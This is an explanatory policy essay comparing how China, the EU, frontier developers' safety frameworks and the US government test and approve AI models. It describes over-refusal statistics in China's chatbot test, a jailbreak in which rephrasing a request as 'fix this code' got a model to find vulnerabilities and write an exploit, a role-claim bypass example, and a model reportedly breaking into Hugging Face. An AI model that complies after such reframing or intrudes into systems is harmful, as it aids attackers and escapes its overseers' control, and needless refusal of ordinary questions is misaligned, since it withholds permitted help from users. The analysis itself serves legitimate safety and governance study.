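- Of 300 questions it should refuse, it refuses 287, or 95.7%. It needed 285, so it passes.
- Of 300 questions it should answer, it refuses 17, or 5.7%. The limit is 15, so it fails.

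The chatbot has to reach all four results, so the company can't claim compliance. It must make the model less cautious about ordinary questions, such as those on Chinese history, while still refusing at least 285 of the prohibited ones.

The company might also draw another sample. Suppose the chatbot would refuse 6% of all the questions it ought to answer, which is over the limit. In a random sample of 300, it will still refuse 15 or fewer, and so pass, about 28% of the time. The standard doesn't limit how many samples a company may draw, so a company willing to ignore its failures would probably pass within a few attempts. Requiring a larger sample, or counting only the first one, would mostly fix this.

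Another weakness of the pass mark for safe answers is that it applies to the whole sample, not to each risk. A bank of 2,000 questions needs only 20 on endangering people's health, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about ten. A chatbot that answered all of them dangerously would lose about one percentage point, and the chatbot in the example could do that and still pass.

### Who writes and marks the test?

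The standard fixes the size of the test and the pass mark, but the company writes the questions, sets the criteria for deciding whether an answer contains one of the risks, and marks the answers. A score of 92% is therefore harder to compare between chatbots than a stopping distance of 68 metres is between cars, because the chatbots may have faced tests of quite different difficulty.

Under TC260-003, a company could hire an outside agency to do the assessment, but according to Bit Wise, industry insiders said that essentially nobody did. If the company did the assessment itself, at least three people had to sign the report: its legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment, and the person in charge of the legality check. This at least gave the signers a reason to worry about an invented result.

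TC260-003 was also less rigid than its numbers make it seem. A company that did not meet a provision could report this and either explain, with proof, how it had achieved the same safety in another way or describe how it planned to comply later. The overall conclusion would then be that the company "partially" met the requirements. The 2025 standard has no such clause, and each item is found either compliant or non-compliant.

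### From the company's test to the regulator's

Passing its own test only gets a company as far as the regulator. The fullest account of what happens next is by Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, who interviewed Chinese lawyers with experience of the process between April and June 2024. It goes roughly like this:

1. The company registers its algorithm in a system that predates chatbots. This is largely a formality.
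2. If the product is open to the public, the company also submits a self-assessment report, its user agreement, the rules it gives to the people who label its data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. It gives the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, accounts for testing the model before release. Some lawyers said that the CAC had outsourced this testing to other agencies.
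4. If the officials are not satisfied, the company adjusts the model and they test it again. This can take several rounds.
5. Once the filing succeeds, the service appears on a public list.

According to the Guangzhou municipal government's guide for local companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the provincial office passes each filing to the national regulator. A company that only builds an application on a model someone else has already filed goes through a simpler local registration.

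Scholars disagree about whether to call this a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, writes that many companies now merely register their security assessments with local offices. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, argues that officials turned registration into something like licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The interviews support Sheehan. Whatever its official name, this is approval regulation, because the regulator requires tests, runs its own, and can keep a service offline based on the results.

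### How much do local officials add?

The standard is public, but Bit Wise found no official description of what officials test in the third step. Everyone interviewed expected the tests to focus on politically sensitive content. The sources disagreed on whether provincial offices run tests themselves or just forward documents, and practice may differ between provinces.

Meeting the published pass marks is also sometimes not enough. NetEase, a Chinese technology company that sells compliance services, told developers that provincial offices often demand more than the standard requires. It recommended a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000, and a refusal rate of at least 97% instead of 95%. The chatbot in the example met the standard by refusing 287 of the 300 questions it should have refused, but a 97% pass mark would have required 291. NetEase has a commercial reason to recommend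 extra work, and its advice predates the final standard, but the advice is consistent with what the lawyers said about repeated rounds of testing.

Beijing now gives companies one-on-one guidance on their filings, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). This probably helps companies a good deal, since an official can tell them what a published number leaves out. It also brings back some of the private conversation that a fixed test could have made unnecessary. Unlike an American drug company with a special protocol agreement, the developer has no written agreement to stop the official from asking for more.

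China's regime therefore adds an unannounced standard to a prescribed one. The prescribed standard gives every company the same minimum to prepare for. The unannounced standard lets officials catch a model that has done well only on questions its own developer wrote, but it creates uncertainty, as any unannounced standard does.

### How many services get through?

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, 190 services had completed the national filing by August 2024 and 302 by the end of that year. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports another 446 in 2025. The latest official count, in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice of 20 November, is that 1,245 services had completed the filing by 31 October 2026, and local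 offices had registered another 955 applications that use an already filed model.

In September and October alone, 133 services completed the filing, including three that run on the user's phone and one designed to interact in a humanlike way. The FDA's drug centre took almost two decades to reach a similar number of special protocol agreements. Planning a drug trial is far more work than checking a chatbot's answers, but Chinese officials probably couldn't handle this volume if they had to agree on a separate test with each developer.

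Even with a fixed test, the CAC was struggling with the number of filings in 2024, according to one lawyer who spoke to Bit Wise. The lawyer said it was considering reserving the thorough procedure for high-risk models. The city of Beijing says it has since cut its average filing time to two months.

None of these figures gives a pass rate. The CAC publishes only successful filings, and a company that doesn't succeed can keep adjusting its model and trying again. Some may have spent many months doing so, and others may have given up.

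### What the Chinese test leaves out

The test mainly covers what a chatbot may say. TC260-003 told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it included no tests for these risks. The 2025 standard doesn't mention them, so a company can fully comply without finding out whether its model could help someone make a weapon.

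Adding such questions to the existing bank wouldn't be enough. A 90% pass mark is tolerable for mildly discriminatory remarks, but too low for nerve agents, because it would allow a model to give useful help one time in ten. A standard for dangerous capabilities would need a separate pass mark and much more determined attempts to elicit harmful answers.

The question banks don't require any attempt to trick the model. Bit Wise points out that the tests in the draft consist of simple questions and answers. A chatbot might refuse a direct question about the Tiananmen Square protests but answer it when the user claims to be researching foreign misinformation. This gap is less serious because the standard also requires companies to monitor what users type and watch for attacks once the service is running. A separate Chinese standard covers adversarial attacks on machine learning systems.

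The rules for updates also leave a gap. A company must repeat its safety assessment after an "important" update, but the standard doesn't define "important", and the company does the new assessment itself. Because models change every few months, how often they are reassessed depends heavily on how companies interpret the word.

The test may well work as a means of political control. *China's AI chatbots censor politically sensitive questions, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) describes a study in the journal *PNAS Nexus* in which Chinese chatbots were more likely than foreign ones to refuse politically charged questions or answer them inaccurately. The Chinese chatbots could still meet the 5% limit on unnecessary refusals, because officials may want a chatbot to refuse many of the questions the researchers asked, and each company chooses the questions its chatbot has to answer. The study can't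 separate the effect of the test from that of censored training data or a company's own caution, but it suggests that passing the test is weak evidence that a chatbot is truthful.

### Europe's missing standards

The EU has tried to prescribe standards for a much wider range of AI. Its AI Act lists high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets credit, and sets requirements for all of them. The provider must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records and allow for human oversight. The system must also have an "appropriate level of accuracy". The Act doesn't set a number, and it would be difficult to choose one for both exam marking and border control.

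In 2023, the European Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical detail. Once they finish a standard, the Commission can accept it and publish a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*, which makes it a harmonised standard. A provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence otherwise.

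Providers can show that they meet the law without using the EU's harmonised standards, but then they have to justify their own method. For most of the listed high-risk uses, the provider checks its own system, much as an American carmaker does. For certain biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, it may do so only if it has applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. If it hasn't, or if neither exists, an outside assessor, called a notified body, must check the system and can refuse to certify it. Frontier models follow a separate route, through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

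The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025, but no draft reached public consultation until October 2025, when the one on quality management did. CEN and CENELEC then shortened their procedures, hoping to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026.

The EU has postponed the deadlines for companies to meet the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, set two new dates. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, 16 months later than planned, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, a year later than planned.

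The delay is partly justified because companies would otherwise have had to comply with requirements whose practical meaning nobody had settled. But people who apply for jobs or loans will wait longer for the Act's protections. Europe set itself a harder task than China did. Its standards have to work for many industries, national delegations have to agree on them, and the Commission has to be satisfied that they give effect to a law. In China, TC260 could publish a technical document within months and turn it into a national standard later.

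Finished standards may still contain few pass marks. A standard that applies to both hiring software and credit scoring can tell a provider how to measure accuracy and record the results, but it can hardly set one maximum error rate for both. Providers would then follow the same procedure but choose their own limits, so the presumption of conformity would be evidence that they had followed the procedure, not that their systems make few mistakes.

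## Who writes the tests in frontier safety frameworks?

Developers of frontier models choose their own error limits, and in their frontier safety frameworks they also choose which dangers to test for and how. Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023, and by the end of 2025 twelve companies had frameworks.

Most frontier safety frameworks work in roughly the same way. To address the risk that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the developer describes a capability threshold, such as the ability to guide a person with basic scientific training through the work. It then runs evaluations to see how close the model is to the threshold. It might ask the model hard laboratory questions, or compare how well people do with and without its help. If the model has reached the threshold, or the developer can't rule that out, the developer applies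 safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and tighter security against theft of the model's parameters. The developer can later revise the threshold, the evaluations and the safeguards.

### Three thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, though OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework came out in September 2025. On biological weapons they compare as follows:

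| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon of a known kind | "High": the model meaningfully helps such people create a known threat | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale |
| Higher threshold | The model can replace the rare experts a well-funded team would need for a new kind of weapon | "Critical": the model helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help | None |
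| What follows | Filters on answers, access controls, continual attempts to break the safeguards, security against theft | Safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | Safeguards, and a case that they are adequate, before general release |
| Tests | Not specified in advance | Automated tests, with closer expert study where needed | Early-warning tests meant to raise an alert before the model reaches the threshold |
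| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | Internal governance bodies |

None of the three gives a pass mark like the 90% in China's chatbot standard. Whether a model helps a novice "significantly" is a judgement, and two careful teams could test the same model and disagree. Anthropic describes the scenario for its higher threshold fairly precisely. It involves a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists, and a weapon at least as destructive as COVID-19. But Anthropic doesn't specify which test an evaluator should run or what score would count.

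Anthropic also asks less of itself than of the industry. For models at the higher threshold, it recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at "SL4", a level the think tank RAND defined for resisting skilled state-backed hackers. For its own models, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as those for the lower threshold and apply them to more kinds of use. It says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally.

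OpenAI and Anthropic don't watch for the same risks. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyber attack, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's table of thresholds doesn't include cyber attack, though Anthropic says it deals with other risks elsewhere. A model good enough at hacking could therefore cross a threshold in OpenAI's framework without crossing one in Anthropic's.

### Why Anthropic stopped naming its tests

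Anthropic's first framework was closer to a prescribed standard, although the company set it for itself. It specified evaluations in advance and required a new round every three months. It also set figures for how much computing power testers should use to draw out a model's abilities, and for the safety margin between a tested model and a dangerous one.

In October 2024 Anthropic dropped most of this. Staff now had to argue that a model was still far enough from each threshold, instead of running prespecified tests. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests could miss new risks or be too conservative, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The three-month cycle had also pushed teams to prioritize the frequency of testing over its quality.

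Anthropic (2026), in its public history of the policy, lists four ways in which it had fallen short of the old rules by then:

- It finished a round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced the tasks that the policy specified for testing autonomy without changing the policy first.
- Some of its tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model try several times and keeping the best answer.
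- Its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the required safety margin.

These were small lapses, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing them. But in the same update it extended the interval to six months and removed the fixed margin. A carmaker whose brakes failed a required test couldn't lengthen the permitted stopping distance. Anthropic didn't need anyone outside the company to agree that its new rules were better, though they may well have been, since a rushed evaluation can miss things that a slower one would catch.

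In the current version of its safety framework, Anthropic says it cannot give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show whether a model has crossed a threshold. This is useful evidence against prescribing tests for frontier models because Anthropic has tried to do so, although it also benefits from the flexibility of not having them prescribed.

### The promise to pause

Anthropic's best-known commitment was to pause the development and deployment of its models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level of danger (Centre for the Governance of AI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). That commitment lasted until 24 February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

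Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on every developer, and if one pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest safeguards determine how fast AI advances. The developer that pauses also loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

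Two promises to delay remain, both for models that have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every relevant competitor can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one of them is careless, which is the case Anthropic's argument is about. In other situations, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

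The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. GovAI worried that the new policy still depends on Anthropic's reports about itself, and that other developers might use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Anthropic is right that a pause by one company might achieve little. But the old promise was valuable largely because it applied whatever competitors did, so employees and legislators could plan around it. If each company's caution depends on the others' caution, each can cite a rival as its reason to continue.

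In exchange, Anthropic added a requirement that it publish a risk report on its models every three to six months, with its reasons for thinking that the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can usually approve the report themselves. But if an important part of the case is that competitors' models are already just as dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that chooses some of the directors, must approve it too.

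### Has AI doubled the pace of AI research?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research shows how much can depend on a definition. The company considers the threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The threshold also counts as met if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause and progress seems likely to accelerate even more.

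"Double" here means two years' progress in one year. Suppose that developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so doubled progress means an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold one.

Anthropic revised this definition twice within months of the February rewrite. In April it clarified that it meant the pace of progress rather than researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady or slowing progress doesn't count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. It reasoned that other obstacles might keep offsetting the help from AI and so prevent runaway acceleration. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

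In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in a private version of the report. The public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the factor was so close to two. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that those models had plausibly crossed the threshold already. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that they had not.

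On 10 November, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus, a document for investors, that it had met the threshold. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Companies can be liable for misleading investors in a prospectus, so securities law may have done more than AI law to make this decision public.

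Anthropic moved the line in July and declared it crossed four months later, so it's hard to accuse the company of moving it to avoid the consequences. But outsiders can't check the November decision. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep that evidence from helping other developers. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence the November decision rests on.

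Meeting the threshold doesn't by itself stop a release. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, and wants to log all its critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model beyond the threshold. That review may not be required yet, because Anthropic says Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November, has not itself met the threshold.

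### OpenAI's rewrite

Until April 2025, OpenAI's rule was not to release any model that presented more than a "medium risk" (Fortune, 2025). Its current framework allows more dangerous models onto the market if OpenAI judges the safeguards good enough. Experts were split on the change. Some praised the clearer risk categories. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog AI Lab Watch, described the new version as clearly better but not much of a commitment, because OpenAI generally didn't specify how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

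In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. It had rated its earlier models no higher than "High" for cyber attacks. OpenAI paused work on Astra, gathered more evidence and confirmed the rating on 1 September. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

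Between those two decisions, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI also paused about two weeks of training, suspended its largest training run, and made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for training its most capable models. The monitoring checks every piece of text a model produces, is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes, and adds about 20% to the computing cost.

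These steps were expensive, which is evidence that a company's own standard can change what it does. But OpenAI had not been running the monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what that model could do. Safeguards that depend on measured capability will be too weak when the developer underestimates the model.

OpenAI was also rewriting its standard while using it to judge Astra. A drug company that changed its endpoint at a comparable stage would lose the protection of its special protocol agreement. The developer also decides who staffs the tests. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI disputes.

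### How twelve frameworks scored

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, tried to work out how much frontier safety frameworks commit companies to doing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI's researchers adapted 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave the criteria different weights and scored all twelve frameworks on each one. For every score, they recorded the supporting quotations and suggested an improvement.

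Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score from combining the best practices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

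Companies could raise their governance scores a lot by copying each other's practices. Copying would help less with risk analysis and evaluation, the area closest to an evaluation standard, where the combined best practices score only 39%. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored near zero on committing to look for dangers nobody had listed beforehand.

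Independent checks were also scarce. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was zero too, and only Anthropic described such a post in detail. Many companies used noncommittal phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as a pause, and it was often unclear who would make the final decision.

A low score doesn't prove that a company is careless, because SaferAI scored written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. The scores also measure how closely those commitments match an ideal that one of the researchers had helped to design. Under that ideal, developers score higher for specifying safeguards in advance, which Anthropic now considers too rigid. Anthropic's 34% score also predates the February rewrite.

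Another finding was that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. Without a record of changes, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a retreat or a sensible correction. Anthropic publishes such a record, so outsiders can debate its reasons for dropping fixed tests.

### What the law adds

The EU AI Act comes closest to imposing a common test. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", but it doesn't name any. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, consider this omission deliberate, because evaluation methods change so quickly that detailed rules would soon be obsolete. They add that it leaves companies to define the duty while the methods are still disputed.

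The EU's code of practice prescribes a little more. A developer that signs it must write a framework that meets certain criteria and give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The framework must cover at least these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. Anthropic has signed, so the framework it gives the AI Office must cover cyber attacks even if the thresholds in its own policy do not. Developers still set the thresholds and choose most of the tests.

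A developer doesn't need the AI Office's consent to release a model. But since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. These powers give developers a reason to take the AI Office's opinion of their frameworks seriously.

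California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days, which partly answers SaferAI's complaint about unexplained revisions. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, but SaferAI's researchers note that it remains unclear what counts as violating one's own framework. The law could reward vagueness, because skipping a retest plainly breaks a promise to retest every three months but hardly breaks a statement that the company "may consider" retesting.

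New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks, but the state can't enforce this requirement until the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Companies may write frameworks for these laws that are separate from their better-known ones. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework for SB 53 and the EU code. It describes the separate Preparedness Framework as the foundation of OpenAI's approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic also addresses SB 53 in a separate document. A company might therefore abandon a voluntary promise without violating the framework that California enforces, though a court may not treat the documents as fully separate.

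### Could anyone refuse?

Negotiation requires a second party whose agreement matters. Anthropic's board must approve changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an outside review of a risk report. These powers can hinder a chief executive who wants to move quickly. But the board and the Trust are both part of the governance of the company whose models are being tested, so any agreement between them and the executives is still internal to that company.

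Outside reviewers are independent but have no power to refuse approval. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined another part of the August report for METR. They had no veto, but Anthropic could have vetoed their review or redacted any of it. Anthropic did neither, and METR expects different terms in future.

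The AI Office comes closest to being a party that developers negotiate with. It could tell a developer that its planned tests were too weak, and the developer would have to weigh the risk of a later fine or withdrawal order. If the two agreed on better tests before the developer ran them, that would in effect be negotiation. Neither state law creates a similar role. California can penalise a company for breaking its framework, but can do much less about a weak framework that the company follows. The federal reviews under Executive Order 14409 are separate from both.

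In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic proposes that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. A developer could still choose the tests behind its argument, but it would no longer decide whether to accept them.

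## How has the United States reviewed frontier models since June 2026?

In June 2026 the US government showed that it could take a frontier model off the market. On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary review of AI models with advanced hacking abilities. Ten days later, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to shut off its two newest models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the release of its newest models at the government's request. Both events came before the review was ready; agencies had until 1 August to design it.

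### What the order sets up

Section 3 of the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gives the Treasury, War and Homeland Security departments two main tasks.

The agencies must develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. A model that scores above a set threshold counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see its model's results.

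They must also design a voluntary framework with AI developers. Under it, a developer can:

- ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose those partners, who get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

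The administration had earlier suggested a 90-day window, according to the Miami Herald's *White House orders early access to new OpenAI models*. News reports often describe the 30 days as a period before public release, but the order puts them before the release to trusted partners. It doesn't limit how long those partners may have the model before everyone else does, so the total delay before public release could be longer than 30 days.

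The NSA director's threshold determines which models the government wants to examine, but the order doesn't specify what result would make a model safe to release, or what officials should do if they dislike what they find. The threshold also concerns only hacking, so it wouldn't cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. Officials therefore can't cite section 3 as authority to require a licence, but the clause doesn't forbid them to use other laws, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact.

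### Earlier testing agreements

The government was already testing unreleased models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

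By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers measure capabilities that the safeguards would block. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

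These agreements cover access to the models but don't define what test result is good enough. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

CAISI can't stop a release either. The power to restrict exports belongs to another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that evaluating models isn't the bureau's main job. Approval regulation combines testing with the power to veto a release, but in the US these were in separate offices.

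### The order to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public and used classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests.

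Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had helped it attack the model's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the release date several times and that the government hadn't objected.

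Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. On Friday officials spoke with Anthropic for hours but couldn't persuade it to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

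The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models, no matter where they were located. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

The legal basis was an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a particular company now needs a licence to export something. Export rules cover sending technology abroad and releasing it to a foreigner inside the US. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that using a chatbot counts as either. The user gets an answer but never sees the model's parameters or code, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

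The rule on releases to foreigners inside the US excludes programs in machine-readable form, even though a skilled person can work backwards from them to the original code. That exclusion weakens a reply the department could make, that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers. The letter also relied on a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the ban to citizens of every foreign country. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech sued over the directive.

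### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Unnamed sources told Axios that Amazon's researchers had reached parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security. A source familiar with the government's thinking said that Anthropic had dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access. A senior White House official quoted by the Atlantic Council said the government turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours".

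Anthropic disputes most of this. It says the government gave it no details of the threat, and that the jailbreak exposed nothing dangerous. According to CEPA, a think tank, the researchers behind the jailbreak took open-source code with known security flaws, added some flaws of their own, and asked Fable 5 to review the code for security problems. The model refused, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code" instead.

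Fable 5 found several vulnerabilities this way and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could also reproduce the exploit, even its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert, who told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to it. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders made a similar argument in an open letter.

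Anthropic has the better evidence about what Amazon found, because its comparison names the models and the tasks, while officials never published a specific threat. But Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and the result shows only that these particular answers were harmless. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so only the safeguards prevent the public from using hacking abilities that Anthropic considers too dangerous for general release. An official who had just learned of one flaw in those safeguards could reasonably worry about others.

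This would have been a good reason to demand urgent tests. If Anthropic's account of the call is right, it is a weaker reason for setting a 90-minute deadline without giving technical details, because a company can't fix a flaw that nobody has described to it.

The eventual fix also raises doubts about how much danger there was. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which was one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit. If Anthropic's tests are right, the fix probably made little difference to an attacker.

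Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed way to measure how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If Anthropic is right that Amazon's technique adds little to existing tools, it would score low on that criterion, but it would probably score high on ease of use, since typing "fix this code" takes no skill. Anthropic's outline gives no formula for combining the scores, so the two sides could have used it and still disagreed.

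### The terms for bringing the models back

On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick set out the terms in a letter to Anthropic. According to the Atlantic Council, the company agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity, and Mythos 5 would remain restricted to approved US organisations. In its own announcement, Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for research.

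Most of these terms are about Anthropic's future conduct, and none required Fable 5 to reach a particular result on a test. CAISI did test the safeguards, and according to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new ones were "extraordinarily strong". That assessment does little to support the case for having withdrawn the model. The parties negotiated in private, and the Atlantic Council complains that this left no clear guidance for the next company.

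### OpenAI's limited preview

The next company was OpenAI. Two White House offices, one in charge of cybersecurity and the other of science and technology policy, asked it to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

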